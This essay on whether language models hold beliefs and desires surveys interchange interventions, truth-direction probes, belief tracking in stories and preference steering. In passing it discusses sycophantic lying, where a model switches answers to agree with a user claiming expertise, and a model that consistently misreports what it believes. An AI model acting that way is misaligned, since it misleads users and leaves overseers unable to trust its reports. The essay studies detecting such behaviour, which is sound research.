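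Uniformity means that the state encodes truth in the same way for every topic. If a model used one direction in its activation space for truth but reversed it for claims about numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two encodings. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition because interpreters can do little with a state that they can't locate for a new topic. Better tools could make the condition easier to satisfy.

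Use means that the model tends to rely on the state, as it would on a belief, to determine its output. This is hard to test because output also depends on the model's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but lead them to give different answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a hypothetical example. A model reads that it is raining and that someone who doesn't want to get wet can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. If an experimenter pushed the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend the newspaper instead.

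They don't frame the conditions as interchange tests, but three of the four translate easily:

| Condition | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Change the claim and read the state, without a swap | The value follows the facts |
| Coherence | Swap the state between a claim and its rewording, then between the claim and its negation | The first swap changes nothing and the second reverses the answer |
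| Uniformity | Copy the state from a claim about cities into a run on a claim about numbers | The swap works as well as one between two claims about cities |
| Use | Swap the state, then ask for a judgement, an inference and a recommendation | All three change as they would if the belief had changed |

An ordinary IIA on a single true-or-false task measures use on that task, with accuracy mixed in, because the high-level model assigns the copied value according to the facts. Any of these components would have an IIA of 90%:

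- The component has the right value for 90% of claims, and the model always follows it.
- The component has the right value for every claim, but the model follows it only 90% of the time.
- The component is always right and the model always follows it, but the coding reverses between subjects, and one test swap in ten crosses from one subject to another.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to report how accurately they can read the component, and give separate IIAs for swaps within and between subjects.

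### Harding's conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks a more general question: when does a pattern of activations represent any property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun? She gives three criteria:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

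The first corresponds to accuracy and the second to Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion. Harding includes the third because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In her example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. An interchange test could check this by replacing the component's value with its value from a sentence where "waltzes" is clearly a noun. If the model then accepts the original sentence, the original value was probably a misrepresentation.

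Researchers can't run this test if they discard every input the network gets wrong, so even an IIA of 100% on the remaining inputs provides little evidence about misrepresentation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything, so they don't help identify which states are representations. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, because any state that assigns truth values could assign a wrong one. That is true in principle, but only a test on real errors shows whether the model's mistakes come from that state.

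Harding limits her criteria to representations in parts of a system, not the beliefs of the whole system. A component could represent "noun" by her standards, and no one would say on that basis that the model believes anything.

### From truth probes to truth directions

Early work tested mainly for accuracy. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and the probes did very well. But their statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A probe that does no better than chance on negations has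 probably learned something other than truth. Probes that Burns and colleagues had trained for coherence instead of accuracy were fragile too.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether a model used a candidate truth direction they had found. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe the test, Marks and Tegmark asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and moved its activations from the "true" side of the direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. If the model's answers get systematically worse, that is evidence that it was using the direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls Marks and Tegmark's directions "highly causal". But a component that only carried the verdict "true" or "false" to the output would also pass this test. The umbrella case is more demanding because the model has to use the claim to reach a different conclusion.

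Marks and Tegmark also found that the truth direction could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein considered this weak evidence against uniformity. Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that only more capable models have consistent truth directions, though it doesn't test whether the models use them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning tasks, and that an instruction to judge correctness changes them considerably. The difference in layers doesn't necessarily violate uniformity, since Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a belief that moves from layer to layer if researchers had a rule for finding it. It is harder to reconcile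 uniformity with a truth direction that depends on the instructions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, where the model first answered a science question one way, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

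A single probe trained on all the data did well on every type, including sycophantic lying. So a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on one type of data may miss it. Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and still found directions that worked for only one type. They conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist.

To find out which of these directions affect the output, they took a smaller Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, then added a truth direction to the activations at layer 15 and measured the change in

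log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. So in this experiment the direction that best satisfies uniformity fails the test of use, and the specific directions, which pass by a small margin, are not uniform. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum but the model doesn't use it.

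That is only one possible explanation. All the questions were factual, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are modest and change the model's confidence rather than reliably reversing its answers. They also added a fixed amount of each direction instead of copying a value from another run, so they may have created activations that no input produces.

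Pushing activations in any direction can disturb many outputs, so such experiments need a control. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shifts activations both ways along a candidate truth direction and compares the effect on the correct words with the effect on random words. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence that the direction concerns truth.

Even a well-controlled intervention supports only a limited claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions show how a change affects some measure over a set of prompts, and that claims about what a model would have done under an untried intervention are largely unverifiable. The belief role consists largely of such claims. An experimenter can test any one of them by running the swap, but can't test them all.

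### The lookback study

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to find out how language models answer questions about what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. Under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". Some stories add sentences about who can see whom.

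Prakash and colleagues tried 15 language models on these stories. Only three were right more than 80% of the time both with and without the sentences about visibility:

| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |

Their high-level model for the stories without visibility sentences works like a program that stores the location of a piece of data and looks it up later:

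1. Mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Next to each drink, store the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, find the drink stored with the same two marks, and retrieve that drink's own mark.
4. Use this mark to find the drink itself, and answer with its name.

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. They tested step 4 with pairs of stories. For example, in the base story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is then "tea".

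The experimenters then copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the source run into the base run. If this activation holds the name of the drink, the answer should become "tea". If it holds only the mark "first", the answer should become "beer", because beer is the first drink in the base story. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to look up the drink's name between layers 52 and 56.

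The answer "beer" is impressive because it is not correct for either story. Swapping a component with no influence would leave the answer at "coffee", giving a baseline IIA of 0%. The swaps after layer 56 succeeded in all 80 pairs tested. If the pairs were independent, the true success rate is above about 96% with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to stories the model already answers correctly, because Prakash and colleagues had discarded the rest.

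They located the other steps in the same way:

| What the experimenters copied | Predicted change | Layers where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | The answer becomes the base story's other drink | 20 to 34 |
| The drinks' activations, exchanged between first and second place | The same | 33 to 38 |
| The last token | The answer becomes the drink in the source answer's position | 34 to 52 |
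| The last token | The answer becomes the source story's drink | After 56 |

The first row has a useful control. If the experimenters also let the drinks' activations change, the stored marks and the marks from the question change together and still match, so the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay the same. In this control, the swap lost most of its effect.

When one character can see the other, a third lookback apparently connects the sentence about visibility to the question. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which she couldn't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying only the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both together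 worked from layer 10 onwards. This pattern fits a lookup that needs matching marks on both sets of tokens. It is less certain what the lookup retrieves, and Prakash and colleagues call their account of it speculative.

Most of these swaps replaced a layer's whole vector at a given token. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers also trained a method to pick out a smaller subspace, and the main results held when they swapped only that subspace. They tested only whole vectors on the other two models and got similar results. In three-character stories without visibility sentences, Qwen used the same lookbacks as it did with two characters. When the three-character stories included those sentences, none of the three models could consistently answer.

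The mechanism also appeared in BigToM, an existing collection of more natural stories in which some characters have false beliefs. The swaps worked at similar layers, 33 to 51 for the mark and after 59 for the answer, but the subspaces were substantially different from those in the original stories. An experimenter who identified the component using stories about Bob and Carla would probably miss the mechanism in BigToM. The algorithm seems to be uniform across the two sets of stories, but the component differs, and Herrmann and Levinstein's condition concerns the component.

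### A character's belief and the model's own

None of this means that the language model itself holds Bob's belief. A novelist can keep track of what a character believes about a murder without believing it herself. The state that tracks Bob's belief should respond to what Bob has seen and help predict what he will do, whereas the model's own belief about the bottle should respond to all the model's evidence and guide its answers and advice.

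The stories about Bob and Carla can't fully separate the two. Nobody in them is mistaken, because a character who didn't see a drink being poured has no belief about it. The high-level model also has no separate variable for belief. It matches a character and a container to a drink, and the same lookups might answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" just as well. Gemma appeared to do something similar in the experiment by Li and colleagues, finding the position of a sentence such as "John fills a cup with beer" and retrieving the name.

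A better test would let Carla secretly replace Bob's beer with water. The experimenter could then swap a component and ask three questions:

| Question | If the component holds Bob's belief | If it holds the model's belief about the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe is in the bottle? | Answer changes | No change |
| What will Bob say if a customer asks for beer? | Answer changes | No change |
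| What is actually in the bottle? | No change | Answer changes |

Even with a perfect result in the middle column, the state could still be a belief of the model's own, with a different content. If the model uses the state as a premise in its own reasoning about Bob, the state may be the model's belief that Bob believes the bottle contains beer. But because Bob exists only in a story, the state may be closer to an assumption made for the story than to a belief.

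Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, and that this distinguishes belief from other states that carry information or represent the world. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife without being beliefs. Imagining represents the world, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In their view, training on text alone gives a model's states a different standard, which is how well they help to predict the text. A model might even predict its text best with a simple but false picture of the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard, so a fine-tuned model may have beliefs even if the original model had none.

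Interchange interventions cannot test for this standard, because two networks with identical weights would pass and fail the same tests even if one had been trained for truthfulness and the other had come about by accident. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, only the first might have beliefs. Someone who follows Lewis and defines belief by its typical causes and effects has no reason to treat the two networks differently.

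### If belief is a pattern of behaviour

The search for a component assumes that a belief is something inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two views on which having beliefs requires no particular internal structure. Dispositionalists would credit Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, with beliefs because of how he behaves. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone believes P if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent makes good sense of its behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system with only the right behaviour and reasoning would be a borderline case.

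Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and a program for making plans. In one experiment, such an agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they wanted and planned accordingly. That behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for one of the agent's beliefs is a sentence in its memory file. If so, a search of only the network's activations would miss the belief. An experimenter could instead swap the sentence for another and see whether the agent's plans changed.

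Behaviour can also provide more evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's beliefs by whether it answers related questions consistently, and finds that larger models do so more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players in a game who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. They wrote 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

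Call the hidden number z. It lies between 0 and 1, and Smolin and Wilder interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The numbers α_j and β_j are the same for all cases. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, for example, the model says yes 20% of the time when z is 20%, half of the time when z is 33%, and 80% of the time when z is 50%. This simple form matters, because with enough freedom in the formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all. It is the behavioural counterpart of restricting the alignment map.

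Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's answers to one kind of prompt and used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (chance would be 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate for decision framings and whole areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

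An interpretationist could reasonably take this as evidence of belief, at least in these three areas, but it doesn't show that any component holds z. In the invented network with two paths to its answer, both components agreed on every ordinary input, so its behaviour would fit a single hidden number even though the network stores the fact twice. A model that consistently misreported the patient's risk in all 16 prompts would also fit the formula, and z would then measure what it pretends to believe. So Herrmann and Levinstein's hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states is still a reason to examine them.

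A belief may also belong to a single running instance of a model instead of the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then continued the reasoning separately several times from the same point and compared the beliefs they inferred. They think it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to a single instance, because beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. An interchange intervention copies a value from one instance into another, so it tests a role that many instances share and may miss what is specific to one conversation.

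For a dispositionalist or an interpretationist, a failed search for a belief component is no evidence that the model lacks the belief. A successful search can still help predict the model's behaviour in untested situations by identifying the component that drives its answers. The search matters more for representationalists, who hold that beliefs are internal representations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel's 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of this view. On that view, if a thorough search finds no internal state that plays the role of the belief, the model probably lacks the belief, however well it behaves.

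## Testing a desire variable together with a belief variable

A desire shows up mainly in action, and only in combination with belief, whereas a belief can show up in an answer about the facts. On Stalnaker's account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, someone desires P if she tends to act in ways that would bring P about if her beliefs were true. A traveller who wants to keep dry may still leave her umbrella at home because she expects sunshine.

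In the umbrella task, the answer to the question about wet pavements depends only on Belief, so that question can test the Belief component alone. No question does the same for Desire, because a network could correctly report what the traveller wants and still ignore the wish when deciding whether to pack. The high-level model therefore needs both variables, and some swaps have to take the values of Belief and Desire from two different sources.

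### Which swaps separate belief, desire and intention

Suppose an agent packs an umbrella only if it believes it will rain (B) and wants to stay dry (D), and the four combinations of B and D are equally common. A researcher proposes that one of the agent's components represents B, but the component actually represents the decision, "B and D". This is closer to an intention, which Carruthers describes in *Pleasure and Desire* as the result of deciding in light of one's beliefs and desires.

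Copying this component makes the agent do whatever it did on the source input. The hypothesis predicts that the agent will pack if B is true on the source and D is true on the base. When B is false on the source, the agent doesn't pack, so the prediction is right for those eight of the 16 pairs. When B is true on the source, the prediction is right only if D is the same on both inputs, which is true of four more pairs. The IIA is therefore 12/16, or 75%, the same as with no swap.

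| Pairs tested | No swap | Decision component proposed as B | Real B component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| The four in which D is true on the base and B differs | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| The one of these whose source has B true and D false | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, every swap should change the answer, so a component with no influence scores zero. The decision component still scores 75% because the decision agrees with B on three of the four sources. Correcting for the floor doesn't lower this score, since the floor in this row is zero. The mistake shows up only in the last row, where the source agent expects rain but doesn't mind getting wet.

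Three pairs are enough to tell the candidates apart. The agent doesn't pack on any of the base inputs, so a component without influence never produces packing:

| Base | Source | If the component holds B | If it holds D | If it holds the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B false, D true | B true, D false | Packs | Doesn't pack | Doesn't pack |
| B true, D false | B false, D true | Doesn't pack | Packs | Doesn't pack |
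| B false, D false | B true, D true | Doesn't pack | Doesn't pack | Packs |

A component that holds both B and D, such as a whole layer's vector, gives the same results in all three rows as a component that holds only the decision. The question about pavements distinguishes them, because its answer changes when B is copied but not when only the decision is copied.

Swapping in components from two sources tests both at once. In the base, B and D are both false. The B component comes from a source where only B is true, and the D component from a source where only D is true. The agent should then pack, although it didn't pack in any of the three original runs. If either component held the decision, copying it would also copy "don't pack".

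Even a component that passes all these tests might only push the agent towards umbrellas when it rains, rather than encode a desire to keep dry. Someone who wants to keep dry will take a raincoat if she believes her umbrella is broken. Researchers should also vary whether the agent believes its umbrella is broken, and check that the same Desire swap leads it to take a raincoat when it does and an umbrella when it doesn't.

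### The maze-solving network

An early attempt to redirect a trained network's goal used a small network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network have activations that track the position of the cheese.

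They replaced these activations with ones from other mazes and looked at the network's move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These figures count any change of move, so they are not IIAs. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

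Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the location of the cheese is closer to the content of a belief. A desire variable would determine whether the network heads for the cheese or the corner, wherever they are. The nearest test used a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A mouse that can't see the cheese and a mouse that doesn't want it both go to the corner. The network has no other task that depends on where the cheese is, so no test like the pavement question can tell these two cases apart.

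The network's choice between cheese and corner also depended on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it should respond only to the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Whatever draws this network to the cheese therefore fits the role of desire only loosely.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a more recent network that predicts where observed people are heading, with separate channels for their beliefs and desires. The researchers held the belief channel fixed and replaced a desire to attend class with a typical desire to get food. The predicted destinations shifted towards places that serve food. This is the right kind of intervention, but the designers built in the channels, and the desires belong to the people observed,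 not the network. The result doesn't show that a language model develops such a variable by itself.

### Preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiments on a language model's own preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.87.

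The direction the researchers found responds to changes in what the model prefers. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose roughly in line with the model's choices. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the normal assistant persona, but this order reversed when the researchers told the model to play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a probe trained on another model's summary of the same text, so the wording of the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the change.

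Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the intervention. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This method is steering, which shifts activations by a chosen amount, rather than an interchange intervention.

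In one experiment, researchers copied activations into the original run from a run that presented the same two tasks in the opposite order. They copied only the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn. This reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. In a follow-up on 200 cases, the choice reversed 84% of the time with the same tasks, 75% with new labels for the tasks, and 31% when the original run contained two unrelated tasks.

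Gilg and colleagues tentatively conclude that the marker stores the finished choice, partly as a position ("the second task") and partly as the identity of the preferred task. The position part makes sense because a position can carry over to unrelated tasks. The identity part is harder to reconcile with the experiment, because reversing the order puts the preferred task in the other position, so the two signals should have opposing effects. In either case, the marker looks more like the decision component in the umbrella example than like D. Steering worked best at layers 17 to 26 and the swaps at layers 28 to 34, which fits a preference that leads to a stored choice.

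The steering result also has limits:

- Removing the direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it. Removing random directions disturbed more choices.
- In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better, but steering changed the choice rate by only about six percentage points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.
- The same direction separated true statements from false ones in both models, although the researchers had trained it only on preferences.

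The last result makes it harder to separate a belief variable from a desire variable. Gilg and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang in which a single direction in another Qwen model influenced both value judgements and judgements of truth. Pushing along such a direction might make a task seem more attractive or a claim about it seem more credible.

The experiment with Gemma couldn't separate desire from belief, because choosing a task always led to getting it. A researcher could add a belief variable by sometimes telling the model that the labels are crossed, so that answering "A" leads to task B and answering "B" leads to task A. A component that encodes a preference for task A should then favour the answer "B", while one that only promotes the answer "A" should still do so.

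### Beliefs and values in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated beliefs and values in the same agent. The language model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Probes estimated what the model took its situation to be, and a second method inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The researchers then measured how much value the chosen move a gave up:

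gap = max_a′ E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

g(s, a) is the inferred value of the situation that move a leads to from situation s, and E averages over the situations the model might be in, weighted by its estimated beliefs. A gap of zero means that no other move would have had a higher expected value, given these estimated beliefs and inferred values.

The average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.268 afterwards. But even after the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

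Okcu and colleagues also intervened on the activations for the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Swapping a small subspace between runs never produced the intended move, while swapping the activations for all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer. Changing the text by combining one situation with reasoning written for another worked much better, and the model usually favoured the move that matched the reasoning.

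They chose this site because it showed how decided the model was, so the failed swaps are not evidence against belief or desire variables elsewhere. They never swapped the estimated beliefs or values themselves.

Other recent experiments involve goals, values or preferences but don't test a desire variable by swapping it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probing. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steers models by adding directions for ten human values. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), raising one activation changes a model's choice of number from 17 to 15, which is a preference only in a weak sense. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses swaps between a model and a version of it trained on human preferences, but they measure how much each layer contributes to the effect of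 that training and don't test a desire variable in either model.

None of these experiments swaps belief and desire in a language model and compares the results with a high-level model that contains both. Prakash and colleagues tested a high-level model on stories about characters' beliefs, but it had no variable for what the characters want.

### Do language agents have desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires. The initial description of the agent that planned the Valentine's Day party included a sentence stating this goal. Whenever the agent made plans, a program gave the language model that sentence along with relevant memories. The agent also considered its goals when deciding which new events deserved attention, and some philosophers regard guiding attention as part of the role of desire.

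They think such an English sentence in the agent's memory counts as a desire on most theories, including dispositional ones like Stalnaker's. Jerry Fodor required desires to have content, have causal powers and largely obey common-sense psychology, and the sentence seems to meet all three conditions. On Lewis's view, such sentences qualify because designers built the system so that the sentences would play the roles common sense describes. The main exceptions are theories on which a desire requires a capacity for pleasure or a structure like that of the human mind.

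The sentences may not work as the designers intended, however. A program could store the opposite of each goal and reverse it before use, and then the sentences would not mean what they seem to. An experimenter could check by swapping in sentences from two sources. One might supply the goal of spending the day alone, and the other the belief that the café will be crowded. The agent should then avoid the café. With its original goal, the same belief might lead it to hand out invitations there.

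A successful swap would show that the agent's plans depend on both sentences in the right way, but not how the language model turns them into a plan. Patrick Butlin, who co-wrote the study of Gemma's preferences, accepts that such agents represent goals but doubts that they have desires. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarizes his argument, which starts from Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he believes is off, though he sees nothing good in doing so. The man's state combines with belief to produce action, so it would pass every swap in the umbrella example, yet it hardly seems to be a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for theories that define desire by action. Judging something good can also move a person to bring it about, and some philosophers insist that such a judgment is not the same as wanting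 it.

Butlin therefore adds two conditions. The first is that the system uses its goals in practical reasoning, where an action succeeds if it serves the goal and fails if it doesn't. Tests inside the language model could provide some evidence of this. Suppose one component carried the goal across many tasks, and swapping it led the model to work out new means that suited its beliefs. That would count against the idea that the model simply repeats familiar phrases about parties. The model could still be predicting what a person with that goal would do, since an accurate prediction would need the same belief and desire variables.

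The second condition is that the system acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. People often give up a wish that keeps being frustrated or that conflicts with their other wishes. The party agent's designers fixed its goals in advance, and its periodic reflections changed its memories but not its goals. A swap at a single moment can't test this condition, so researchers would have to frustrate a goal repeatedly and see whether the component or sentence that carries it changes, and whether the agent's other goals change with it.

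## How close a fit must be for a role to count as occupied

Researchers who look for a belief or desire in a language model will probably find, at best, a component that fills most of the role. Whether that component counts as a belief or desire depends on how much of the role it can leave unfilled, and which parts.

### The nearest realization

Lewis explains near-realization with a case in which the detective mistakenly tells the household that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when the right time was 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is true of no one. The listeners would still identify Y as Peacock, because correcting that one detail makes the story true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else.

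He concludes from this that the names in a theory refer to the members of its nearest realization, as long as exactly one is nearest and it is near enough. Otherwise, the names refer to nothing. He calls near-realization "hard to analyze, but easy to understand" and does not analyze it further.

He also builds some tolerance into the theory itself. A few of the platitudes about the mind may be false, so he defines mental terms by most of them rather than all. If there were ten platitudes and "most" meant at least six, satisfying any of 386 combinations of them would be enough. A set of states could then violate four platitudes and still satisfy the definition exactly, without having to count as a near-realization.

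In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) makes tolerance for an imperfect fit part of how a role's occupant gets its name. In his example, thermodynamics implies that some quantity does what entropy is supposed to do, "or near enough", and "entropy" names whatever does. He writes that an imperfect occupant of a role deserves the name imperfectly, but may deserve it well enough.

### Missing cases and missing clauses

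Suppose a researcher writes out the belief role as ten clauses and tests two network components 100 times on each clause. Component A passes 90 of the 100 tests for every clause. Component B passes every test for nine clauses and none for the tenth. Both pass 900 of the 1,000 tests, so a pooled score of 90% cannot distinguish them.

Component A may not fall short of the role at all, whereas component B violates one of its clauses. Lewis's platitudes describe what someone in a given state tends to do "with so-and-so probability". If people who expect rain and want to keep dry take precautions 90% of the time, a component that leads to precautions 90% of the time completely satisfies the clause about precautions. Elliott makes the same point in *Of Mice and Madmen* about a paralysed man in pain who cannot wince or cry out. Common-sense psychology allows for people like him, so his case doesn't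 show that pain fills its role imperfectly.

The platitudes don't come with numbers, so a researcher who wanted to hold a component to the human standard would have to measure it.

Even if every clause holds in 90% of cases, the ten may rarely hold together. If no two clauses ever fail in the same case, the failures use up 10 × 10% = 100% of cases, and all ten clauses never hold at once. If all the clauses fail in the same cases, all ten hold 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The results look different again if only some of the clauses have to hold:

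| When the clauses fail | All ten hold | At least nine hold | At least six hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same case | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Independently | 35% | 74% | 99.8% |
| Always in the same cases | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose a component satisfies each of the ten platitudes that define a role in 90% of cases. If the failures never coincide, it satisfies nine platitudes in every case. If they always coincide, it satisfies all ten in 90% of cases and none in the rest. The requirement that most platitudes hold favours the first pattern, but someone relying on the component might prefer the second, especially if she could predict when it would fail.

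Elliott finds this ambiguity in Lewis's 1980 definition, on which a state occupies a role in a population if the population's members fit the role "with few exceptions". This could mean that almost everyone fits completely, or that everyone fits almost completely. Elliott thinks the first reading is too strict because people vary too much, and the second because a few people are too unusual. He requires only that almost everyone fit almost completely. If "almost" means nine in ten in both places, the component with independent failures doesn't qualify and the other two do, although every clause of the role holds equally often in all three.

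To find out which row of the table applies, researchers have to test several clauses in the same case. In a network, they can make one swap and then ask several questions from the same starting point.

Elliott also separates two directions of fit. People who are in pain typically behave as if they are, and people who behave as if they are in pain typically are. An actor who often pretends to be in pain fits the first generalisation but not the second, and a stoic fits only the second. Setting a component to "rain" and observing the model's behaviour tests the direction from state to behaviour. Researchers also need to check how often the component is in its "rain" state during ordinary runs in which the model acts as if it expects rain. If it rarely is, that would suggest that something else often produces the behaviour.

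### Whether some clauses are essential

Component B's missing clause might be minor, or it might be the one that connects belief to action. Counting clauses doesn't distinguish between these failures. Papineau (1996) raises this objection to the "most of the platitudes" rule in his paper *Theory-Dependent Terms*. He also finds "more than half" too exact a standard, and points out that philosophers have no settled way of counting assumptions. For example, "People avoid rain and snow" could count as one platitude or two.

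Papineau divides the assumptions about a term into those that definitely belong to its definition, those that definitely don't, and those whose status nobody has settled. For "atom", the definite part might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition may be unsettled. This does no harm, because everything that fits the definite part has a nucleus, so "atom" refers to the same things either way.

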